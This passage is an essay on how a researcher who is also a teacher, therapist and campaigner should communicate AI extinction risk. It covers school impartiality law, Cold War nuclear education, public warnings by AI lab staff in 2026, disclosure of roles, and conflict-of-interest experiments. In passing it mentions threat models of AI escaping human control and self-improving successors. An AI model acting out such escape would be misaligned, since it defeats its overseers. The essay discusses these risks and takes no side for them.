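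- Committed impartiality gives the same fair hearing, but the teacher also says what she thinks and invites pupils to criticise it.

Kelly favoured the last of these. He thought a teacher who asks pupils to state and defend their views ought to show them how an adult does it. A teacher who practises neutral impartiality can reply that, like a therapist, she isn't hiding anything if she openly says she won't share her view.

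The researcher should say "my own guess is 15%" in class, just as she should before the committee, because, as Tillson points out, reporting a belief recommends it less strongly than stating it as a fact. Warnick and Smith defend "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses a position, gives her reasons, and encourages pupils to look for mistakes in them. Tillson worries that a teacher who advocates a position for long enough will be pushing it, whatever she intends. He also notes how much she can convey unintentionally by nodding at one pupil's answer and raising an eyebrow at another's.

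Hess and McAvoy saw something similar in the largest study of such classrooms, *The Political Classroom* (2015). Between 2005 and 2009 their team followed 1,001 students taught by 35 teachers at 21 high schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. They surveyed the students, observed lessons, interviewed students and teachers, and phoned some students after they left school. Most students thought it was fine for a teacher to share an opinion but resented one who pushed it. They tended to believe that the teacher would not sway them and to worry more about their classmates. Some teachers who meant to be neutral revealed their politics through jokes and sarcastic asides, which Hess and McAvoy called "political seepage".

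They concluded from this that no single rule on disclosure suits every teacher. McAvoy (2023) describes disclosure as a professional judgment that depends on the class, including the pupils' ages and politics, on what research shows, and on the teacher's aims.

The study is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The same limitation applies to a survey reported by Education Week (2025), in which only 17% of students called educators "very influential" on their political beliefs, putting teachers ahead of only podcasts, print media and radio. These findings also concern politics, on which many teenagers already have opinions from home. Fewer will have heard their parents argue about whether AI can be controlled, so a scientist who says 15% to a class with no opinion may well persuade most of the students.

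That is a good reason for the researcher to wait until pupils have worked through the arguments and made their own estimates. She should then give hers if they ask. If the school introduced her as someone who studies AI catastrophe for a living, the pupils will guess at her view, just as the committee would, and probably guess too high.

### What the law allows

The law gives schools in England less freedom than this discussion suggests. Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils get "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up. Because these duties fall on the people who run the school, they also apply when a visiting scientist or campaigner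 gives the lesson.

In 2007 a school governor, Stewart Dimmock, went to court to stop the government from distributing *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, to secondary schools. The judge, Michael Burton, found the film's science broadly accurate but listed nine points on which it departed from mainstream opinion. For instance, Gore had suggested that melting ice could raise the sea by up to 20 feet in the near future, but scientists expected such a rise to take millennia. Burton allowed schools to show the film as long as they had guidance notes that corrected it. He also held that a balanced presentation doesn't require equal time for each side.

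Gore put the wrong time span on a real danger, and a teacher could easily do the same with AI by quoting a figure for this century as if it covered the next ten years.

The government's 2022 guidance, *Political impartiality in schools*, again uses climate change as an example. Schools needn't balance the science with unsubstantiated claims that humans aren't warming the planet, but what to do about the warming may be a political issue. The guidance generally tells staff to avoid expressing their own political views to pupils unless they are confident that this won't amount to promoting those views. In an English classroom, the researcher could probably give her 15% as a scientific estimate if she explained the disagreement around it. She would be taking a risk if she added that Parliament should therefore halt AI development.

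The United States has no national law requiring teachers to be balanced, and states and local school boards make most decisions about teaching. In 2003 Deborah Mayer, a teacher in Indiana, was discussing an article about the approaching Iraq war with her class when a pupil asked whether she had ever taken part in a peace demonstration. She said she had honked her horn in support of one. Parents complained, and the school didn't renew her contract. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that even if her answer was the reason, the Constitution didn't protect it, because a school employs teachers to say what it wants taught. The court added that children who have to be at school shouldn't be subject to a teacher's idiosyncratic views. An American teacher who truthfully answers a direct question about AI may therefore have less protection than an English one, although no statute requires her to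 be balanced.

### Teaching about nuclear war

American schools faced a comparable problem in the early 1980s. In 1983 the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, and the Union of Concerned Scientists published *Choices*, a short unit on conflict and nuclear war for pupils aged about twelve to fourteen. A Washington Post editorial attacked it as political indoctrination, and Albert Shanker, who led the rival teachers' union, called it propaganda. President Reagan told Shanker's members that the material seemed designed to frighten and brainwash children.

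Hand's rule helps to show what was in dispute. Few people doubted what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, so a teacher could state it as fact. Whether the United States should freeze its nuclear arsenal was an open question, and the critics thought *Choices* used the horror of Hiroshima to lead pupils to one answer. A unit on AI would be easier to attack, because its frightening part is itself a forecast.

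Supporters of nuclear education replied that children were already afraid. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack had collected questionnaires from 1,151 pupils between 1978 and 1980, and many described a deep fear that they had no future. But the sample wasn't representative, and the questions brought up nuclear war, so the answers couldn't show how often pupils thought about it unprompted. Better evidence came from a national survey that asked high-school seniors the same question every year. The share who often worried about nuclear war rose from under a tenth in the mid-1970s to almost a third in 1982. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor hid the subject in a list of twenty possible worries, and California teenagers still ranked it near the top, behind the death of a parent.

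This is fairly convincing evidence that many teenagers worried, but it couldn't show whether the worry harmed them or whether lessons increased or reduced it. Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn argued in a 1985 article, *Terrorizing Children*, that adults were creating the fear they claimed to have discovered. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who had spent years interviewing children, found the fear mostly among the children of well-off parents who were active in the campaign against nuclear weapons. To learn whether a lesson frightens pupils, someone has to question them before and after it and compare them with a class that didn't have it. Anyone planning to teach schoolchildren about extinction by AI could do that quite cheaply.

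### Hope that faces the problem

A teacher who has frightened a class will want to offer it some hope. Maria Ojala, who has studied climate worry among Swedish twelve-year-olds, distinguishes two kinds. Constructive hope accepts that the problem is serious and comes from sources such as trust in other people's efforts or one's own. Hope based on denial comes from believing that the problem is exaggerated.

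For a 2012 paper, she surveyed 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. Those with more constructive hope did more to help the environment, for example by saving energy at home, even after she allowed for their values, their knowledge and the influence of people around them. In both groups, those with more denial-based hope did less. In a later study of 624 high-school students, those with more constructive hope tended to have teachers who took pupils' worries seriously and were positive about the future.

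These are correlations, so being active may make teenagers hopeful, rather than hope making them active. Ojala also measured behaviour, and a false belief can also make people behave well. A teacher can avoid that difficulty when the subject is climate change, because she knows from the science that hope based on denial is mistaken. With AI, she can't rule out that the sceptics are right, so a pupil who feels better after reading LeCun may not be denying anything.

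A teacher can avoid offering false comfort. She can truthfully say that thousands of people are working on AI risk and that governments have begun to argue about it, which gives pupils some reason for constructive hope, but she has no grounds for predicting that "they'll sort it out". Pupils have fewer obvious ways to act on AI risk than on climate change, where they can at least turn down the heating, so she shouldn't suggest that something like a poster competition will make them safer.

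### Younger children

Most published teaching material on AI avoids the subject of extinction. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests that adults ask children how AI products are designed, why companies built them that way and how the products make them feel. In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a draft framework for AI literacy in schools. It concentrates on using, managing and designing AI and on harms such as bias. University students can read a free textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which covers four main sources of catastrophic risk, including AI systems that escape human control. This leaves a gap between school and university material for a sixteen-year-old who has seen warnings about extinction on her phone.

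Those warnings reached parents suddenly in September 2026. *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), a CNN story by Brittany Shammas carried by KEYT, describes Molly Kinder, a researcher on AI and jobs, reading them on her phone in Washington just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye at school. Kinder knew the subject professionally, but said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

She doesn't owe her four-year-old an explanation of AI risk. He can't do anything with the information, and he has no picture of the future that her silence could distort. If he hears something at school and asks whether robots are going to kill everybody, she can truthfully tell him that he is safe today and that lots of grown-ups are working to keep AI safe. She shouldn't promise that nothing bad can ever happen, though parents often say such things and few people would blame her.

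The psychologist Jerome Bruner believed that any subject can be taught "in some intellectually honest form" to a child of any age, a line that inspired Anders and Shudak. Honesty with a ten-year-old might mean telling her that some scientists think very powerful AI could hurt a great many people, that others disagree, and that her mother sometimes worries about it. By sixteen she can understand a median, so her mother has little excuse for withholding the numbers. Julia Wise, who works in the effective altruism movement and has three children, wrote in 2024 of raising them in a kind of twilight, without knowing whether the world was about to get much darker or much brighter. A teenager can understand that as a parent's plain admission of uncertainty.

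A teacher who raises extinction with thirty eight-year-olds makes the decision for thirty families at once, and unlike a parent, she can't choose the right moment for each child or stay with them afterwards. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues against letting schools teach only what all politically reasonable citizens would accept, so parents who dislike a topic don't automatically get a veto. But parents do know whether their own child will lie awake over it. With young children, a teacher can reasonably wait until one of them asks, answer briefly, and tell the parents that afternoon what she said.

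## What if one person holds several of these roles?

Saturday's client could easily come across a video of Wednesday's rally. In it, the therapist who told him he would very probably see his daughter grow up tells a crowd that AI could kill everyone they love. Both statements are consistent with her 15% estimate, but he might fairly wonder which one she meant. A speaker with several roles can plan what to say in each, but she can't control which role a stranger thinks she is speaking in. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had this problem with a far larger audience.

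### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and announced it on X. He wrote that he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies were acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

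Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that current models posed little risk. He worried about AI systems that help build ever more capable successors.

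Specialists had already heard much of this from Hubinger. In an earlier forum essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and explained why he was still very worried about later ones.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blog. Jan Leike gave a similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 and drew about 6 million. The blog attributes the difference to replies from people who still worked at the companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives more weight to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also points out that a false warning can spread in the same way as a true one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right.

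### Candor, blunder or marketing

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treats Hubinger's reply as plain honesty from the person responsible for the work. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, calls it a move that "no public relations team would have signed off on". These readings are compatible because the first judges Hubinger as a scientist and the second as an employee, and a scientist can serve the public well while embarrassing his employer.

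Other people thought Coxon was helping to sell shares. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a value of up to $2 trillion. Hamiel argues that AI companies like talk of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful, which attracts investors. In his view, if one company's chief warns of extinction and a rival's doesn't, the rival's models look weaker. He also thinks it telling that the companies didn't try to silence Coxon or argue with him. Anthropic defended its safeguards, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

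In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no ties to the industry are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of Katja Grace's survey, in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was therefore at least 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Anyone who still quotes the 5% figure, including the invented researcher, should also give the newer result.

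The share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to want Hubinger quiet. Companies must list their risks in documents for investors, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) calls the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". Fear may still be good for business, but a company can profit from a belief that its staff sincerely hold, and Hubinger's earlier essay is decent evidence that he holds this one.

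Outsiders still had reason to be suspicious, because they couldn't see what he stood to gain. Coxon had a better answer to that suspicion. He told Curi that he had left before any of his equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value, which someone who stays at the company can't easily say.

### Which Hubinger people heard

News outlets described Hubinger's job in different ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called him "a current Anthropic employee". The Next Web called him "a serving executive", although the same article explained that his number was a personal estimate and not a company forecast. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributed the figure to an "Anthropic safety researcher" and dropped the word "personally". None of them introduced him as a worried citizen, although "personally" implies roughly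 that role.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says that when most non-technical people hear "10%" from an alignment science lead like Hubinger, they assume it is an expert's estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Gold thinks nobody has the data for such an estimate. He adds that Hubinger only finished college in 2019. Hubinger's short career matters less than the lack of data, since Geoffrey Hinton has worked on AI for half a century and gives a similar figure with no better data.

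Few people are better placed than Hubinger to know whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence, so readers had good reason to give weight to his title when he said that it didn't. They had much less reason to do so when he gave a probability. But he put both claims in the same short post, where only the word "personally" set the probability apart, and a stranger could easily miss it.

Gold would like people at AI companies to warn the public without giving numbers, but if Hubinger had done that, his readers would have had to guess how worried he was.

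A colleague who hears "more than 10%" from Hubinger learns little beyond how worried he is compared with others she knows, because figures of that size are common among people who work on alignment. She assumes that he means future systems and that nobody can calculate the number. Strangers on X lacked this context, and many were just finding out that people who build AI think it might kill them. Because of his title, he sounded to them like Boeing's head of safety giving the odds of a crash. People who hear that expect the planes to be grounded, so they took his post as either a demand to stop or a confession.

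Their alarm was reasonable, and Hubinger's figure is more extreme than the usual comparisons suggest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median of 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. That question also covered outcomes short of extinction and set no ten-year limit. The strangers could easily miss how little evidence supported the number, and that Hubinger wasn't talking about the chatbot on their phones.

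Dethier's imaginary climate scientist went wrong by writing for specialists when he knew that others would read him. Hubinger had less warning that he would be read so widely, because earlier resignations had reached a small fraction of this audience, but a public reply on X is clearly open to non-specialists.

### "Speaking personally"

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, was more careful about his role, opening his post with a bracketed note that he was writing in a personal capacity. He then wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

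The note says that Anthropic didn't approve his words and that nobody can hold the company to them. That is useful, and it is probably why employees can post at all. But it doesn't make what Marks learned at work a private opinion. He knows what senior staff think because he works among them, and his remark about them would be worth very little otherwise. The note also doesn't remove any interest he may have in the company's success.

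"Speaking personally" therefore suits a view that any citizen could hold, such as support for a law to slow AI development, much better than it suits a report from inside the workplace. Hubinger used "personally" only for his 10% estimate, and went back to "we" when he said there was no plan. The estimate was his own rather than Anthropic's official forecast, but his statement about the plan was an admission by someone in a position to know.

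The first "we", in "we really do earnestly believe", is less clear. It might mean Anthropic's management, its staff, or AI researchers in general. A few days later Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, which made it even harder to separate Hubinger's opinion from the company's.

A disclaimer can also get lost when other people quote the statement it came with. Nolan and City AM both kept the one Marks wrote, but some commentators quoted him without it. Bensinger, who does communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, says on his forum profile that his posts give his own views, but adds that he and his employer "agree about an awful lot". This is more candid than the usual disclaimer because it warns readers not to count him and the institute as two independent voices, though it helps only those who look at his profile.

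A personal disclaimer works when listeners already know both of the speaker's roles and can tell which one the speaker is in. Colleagues on a forum usually can, but a stranger who sees a screenshot with a job title under it will probably assume the person was speaking in that job.

### Scientists who campaign on either side

Yoshua Bengio keeps his scientific reporting and his personal advocacy further apart. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose contributors disagree too much to agree on a probability. On 8 October 2026 he published his own essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories.

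The report's other contributors can object to a slanted sentence, whereas Bengio alone is responsible for the essay. Readers who see only one of the two may confuse them. An engineer at OpenAI might take the essay for the verdict of the whole panel, and an official who dislikes the essay might decide that the report must be biased too. Bengio can prevent the first mistake by saying that the advice is his own. He can't do much about the second except run the report so fairly that its sceptical contributors will defend it. When he gives advice, he should also mention that he founded LawZero, a non-profit that does AI safety research and could hire some of the people who follow it.

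The computer scientist Cal Newport campaigns against the AI companies but rejects the claim that their products could end humanity. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he backs a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggests that Congress act next. He also writes as a scientist, explaining that an AI agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, records the result and repeats. He thinks the dangerous agents are a narrow class that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days unsupervised. He says companies would lose little by no longer building them, and he doesn't believe that such agents could become superintelligent on their own.

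The rest is campaigning, and it is less accurate. Nobody at Anthropic had threatened to kill anyone. Newport calls Hubinger and Marks "representatives" of the company but doesn't mention that Marks had said he wasn't speaking for it. He also writes that they "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but Marks's post says that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed an open letter for that purpose. Newport quoted an earlier part of the post and left this out. Readers who trust his explanation of agents because a computer scientist wrote it are likely to trust his account of the post for the same reason, though training in computer science doesn't make that account more reliable.

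### What an employer may forbid

An employee also owes his employer some confidentiality, which can conflict with what he owes everyone else. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

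The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to inform an evaluator may still send it something he had no permission to share. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without knowing what the information was, and OpenAI has reason not to publish it. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at AI companies who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A private evaluator is neither, so the law probably wouldn't cover a message to METR.

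Confidentiality needn't make anyone dishonest. A researcher who tells an evaluator "I'm not allowed to discuss that test" withholds information without misleading him. The researchers' fear about open disagreement is more serious, because people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may stop saying even what the rules allow. Listeners can then learn little from an employee's silence. If OpenAI's remaining safety staff say nothing about the next model, they may think it is safe, or they may fear for their jobs. This is true even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

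### Separating roles, declaring them, or meeting the strictest standard

American lawyers mostly deal with mixed roles by giving them to different people. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.7 generally bars a lawyer from acting as advocate in a trial where he is likely to be a necessary witness. According to the official comment, a witness reports what he knows, while an advocate comments on other people's evidence. If one person does both, jurors may not know whether to treat a remark as proof or as argument. The rule makes exceptions, such as when the testimony concerns something nobody disputes or when losing the lawyer would cause the client substantial hardship. Another lawyer from the same firm can usually take over the advocacy.

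The idea of a "necessary" witness applies well to AI. Thousands of people can argue for a pause in AI development, but very few know firsthand whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence. Hubinger is close to a necessary witness on that point, so he does the most good by reporting what he knows and leaving the campaign to others. His reply came close to this, since he confirmed what Coxon had said and didn't call for any law.

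Coxon acted as both a witness and a campaigner. He reported what executives say in private, raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, and urged other researchers to speak up. Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he offered no documents or specific examples. She quotes a reporter who said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on anyone, because he had revealed no hidden facts about either company's practices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, which the phrase "three years at both" companies doesn't make clear. A campaigner can get by with general claims and a loosely worded CV, but a witness should be more precise about both.

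People can also separate their roles by giving one up. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Matt Clifford said he would step down as chair of a British public research agency after critics objected to conflicts with his new job at Anthropic. But resigning has drawbacks for the public. A former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date, and if every worried researcher followed Bengio's advice, nobody inside the companies would be left to confirm or correct future claims like Coxon's.

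Declaring a role is much easier. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also told readers that he supports open models, which anyone can download, and that he felt exposed because a serious incident could lead to severe restrictions on them. Readers can take that into account when weighing his argument, but they have to work out how much to discount it, and only experiments can show whether people do this well. A declaration also wouldn't have helped Hubinger much. Nearly everyone who read about his estimate already knew where he worked, and they disagreed about whether his job made him more or less believable.

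The remaining remedy is to meet the strictest standard among one's roles whenever the audience is mixed. For Hubinger, that was the standard for an expert witness. He might have written:

> I work on alignment at Anthropic, but this is my own guess, not the company's. I think there's a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. Nobody can measure that, and many researchers would give a much lower number. I don't think today's models could do it. I'm worried about far more capable ones, and at Anthropic we don't yet have a plan for keeping those under control.

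This is only a little longer than what he posted, and it keeps the whole warning. Some headline writers would still have cut it to "10%", but they would have found it harder to present the figure as a measurement because "guess" is in the first sentence.

One person's roles can conflict, however, and then there is no single strictest standard to follow. Someone testifying as a witness has to volunteer information that she may have to keep secret as an employee. She can at least say that there is something she can't discuss, so that her listeners don't mistake her silence for reassurance.

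The hypothetical researcher can handle three of her four roles in this way. She can tell the committee that she also campaigns, name her campaign at the rally, and tell the pupils about both before she gives them her 15% estimate. Disclosure is harder in her work as a therapist. If she tells a frightened client at the first session that she warns crowds about human extinction, she will probably make him worse, but if she doesn't tell him, he may find the video, so she should refer clients who are afraid of AI to another therapist.

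## Do listeners allow for the speaker's role?

When the researcher names her campaign at Wednesday's rally, she is counting on the crowd to use that information. People who know a speech is one-sided can give it less weight, and if they discount it by about the right amount, her omissions haven't misled them. But naming the campaign doesn't help them if they believe her as readily as they would believe a neutral scientist.

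### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk from AI is high, and then he hears a speaker say, "The risk is serious." How much he should change his estimate depends on how likely she would be to say this if the risk were high, compared with if it were low.

If a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is high, he should expect it to be high in 300 of 1,000 cases like this one. A neutral scientist would say the risk is serious with a probability of 0.9 if it is high and 0.1 if it is low. She would therefore say so in 270 of the 300 cases where the risk is high and in 70 of the 700 where it is low. The risk is high in 270 of the 340 cases where he hears her say it is serious, so hearing it should raise his credence that the risk is high to about 79%.

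A campaigner would always say it if the risk is high and would say it 80% of the time if the risk is low, perhaps because even a low risk of extinction seems serious to her. On the same 1,000 occasions, she says it 860 times, and the risk is high on 300 of those. Hearing her should therefore raise his credence that the risk is high only to about 35%.

If he mistakes the campaigner for a neutral scientist, he ends up at 79% when he should be at 35%, about 44 points too high, even if she believed every word. Mistaking a neutral scientist for a campaigner would leave him too low by the same amount. A public that learned to discount everyone who talks about AI risk would therefore be badly informed too.

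To allow for a campaigner's role correctly, a listener has to know her job and also judge how likely she is to call a low risk serious. If he guesses 0.4 when the true probability is 0.8, he will put the chance that the risk is serious at 52%, still 17 points too high. Few people in a crowd know a campaigner well enough to guess accurately.

### Why silence should give a speaker away

Listeners also have to allow for what a speaker leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that fully sceptical listeners could force a speaker to reveal everything, as long as she can't lie and they know she has the information.

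Suppose an AI company has tested a model and given it a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally likely. It can publish the score or say nothing. A company with a 5 will publish. The public can then work out that a silent company has at most a 4, and 2.5 on average, so companies with a 4 or a 3 do better by publishing too. Of the remaining companies, those with a 2 will publish so that nobody takes them for a 1. Only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public can infer that a silent company scored a 1.

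A campaigner's omissions would do little harm if listeners assumed that whatever she left out didn't help her case. If she didn't mention any survey of AI researchers, for example, they would conclude that the surveys were unfavorable. But they would first have to know that such surveys exist, and that she hadn't just run out of time.

Even in a game with none of these complications, people don't reliably reason this way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, gave one player private information and let that player choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their performance. The informed players seem to have anticipated this, since their expectations of how the others would respond were accurate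 on average and closely matched how much they withheld.

People at rallies about AI risk get no such feedback. Nobody tells them the true risk afterward, so those who trusted the speakers too much have no way to find out.

### Warnings about a speaker's motive

Telling people outright that a speaker, such as a campaigner, wants to influence them may do little to help them judge accurately. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment he ran with Don Moore in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, with prizes for accuracy. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population, which was 281 million, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million. Some students also read that whoever suggested the answer was trying to make them guess too high, or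 too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

Jurors are supposed to be better prepared than a crowd to resist this kind of influence. Cain cites a 1999 mock trial in which the plaintiff asked some jurors for $15 million to $50 million in damages and others for $50 million to $150 million. The median award was $15 million in the first group and $50 million in the second, even though the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations weren't evidence.

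Both experiments concerned numbers that people had little idea how to estimate, and the same is true of the probability of extinction for most people. A man who hears a campaigner say "30%" may decide that she is exaggerating and settle on 20%, without asking why he started from 30%.

### What a declaration does to the speaker

Declaring an interest can also change what the speaker says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. They assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators saw the suggestion, looked at the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses.

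Some advisers were also paid for their estimator's accuracy. The others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. For some of these advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed the conflict to the estimator.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
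| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew by about 30%, and they earned about a fifth less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

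Cain acknowledges that people tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The average guess in the last column is within two cents of the jars' true average value of $18.16, but individual guesses varied widely.

He therefore ran a second study with Loewenstein and Moore, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to declare their conflict in their own handwriting about $255,000. This time the declaration made estimators discount the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but they had about $19,000 more exaggeration to correct than when the conflict was hidden.

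Cain suggests two reasons why advisers behave like this. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, and exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that misleading the listener is fair once they have warned him. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms in later experiments, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. A campaigner who excuses her one-sidedness by telling herself that the crowd knows she is a campaigner, and will make allowances, is reasoning in the second way and may become more one-sided as a result.

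Other researchers have had better results with declarations, and some think that ordinary life supplies safeguards that a laboratory lacks, such as feedback, penalties and professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that declarations work best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and suggest that compulsory declarations may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Reputation is a weaker safeguard for advice about AI risk than for advice about house prices, because a buyer can soon find out what a house was worth, but no one can check a forecast about the whole century in time to stop trusting the forecaster.

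Campaigners against AI risk also differ from the advisers in these studies, who mostly exaggerated for a few dollars. Many campaigners are sincere, which may make their claims harder to discount. Cain points out that people tend to picture a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, although much of the bias it causes is unconscious. A listener who correctly judges a speaker to be honest may therefore see no reason to discount her claims at all.

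The campaigner should still name her campaign, because otherwise the crowd can't allow for her role. But she will probably help them more by adding that most AI researchers would give a lower figure than hers. They can use that fact directly, but if they know only that she is a campaigner, they have to guess how much she exaggerates.

### Whether campaigning costs a scientist her credibility

Many scientists worry that people will stop believing them if they campaign at all. John Kotcher, who studies how the public responds to climate scientists, told Eos that scientists face a lot of pressure within their fields to avoid anything that looks like advocacy.

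In the summer of 2014 he and his colleagues tested whether the worry was justified. One of them explained in The Conversation that they asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, which varied from reader to reader. In a climate blog post, *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, dana1981 (2017) reports that Wilson's credibility didn't fall when he called for a strong effort against climate change, but did fall when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. A scientist who campaigns for an unpopular measure may therefore still lose credibility.

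The results reassure scientists who want to speak out, but they are less reassuring about listeners. If people found Wilson just as credible when he was campaigning, they may not have discounted what he said. That did little harm in his case, since the evidence for climate change doesn't depend on his word. A campaigner who gives her own guess about extinction has no comparable evidence behind her, so listeners' trust in her matters much more. The study also measured only how credible people found Wilson, not how far he changed their minds. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they like.

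People in many countries are open to scientists who campaign. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that only 23% thought scientists should not actively advocate for specific policies. But people who want scientists to take sides may still be poor at allowing for this when they judge what those scientists say.

Americans also trust AI scientists less than climate scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025, in which the main reason was fear that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. A researcher who warns about such consequences might escape that distrust, or people might ask why she helped to cause them.

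### Tests with messages about AI

People distinguish sharply between speakers when pollsters ask about them directly. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% of Americans had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, while 34% had no trust at all in the chief executives of AI companies. Experiments that change only the name on a message have found much smaller differences.

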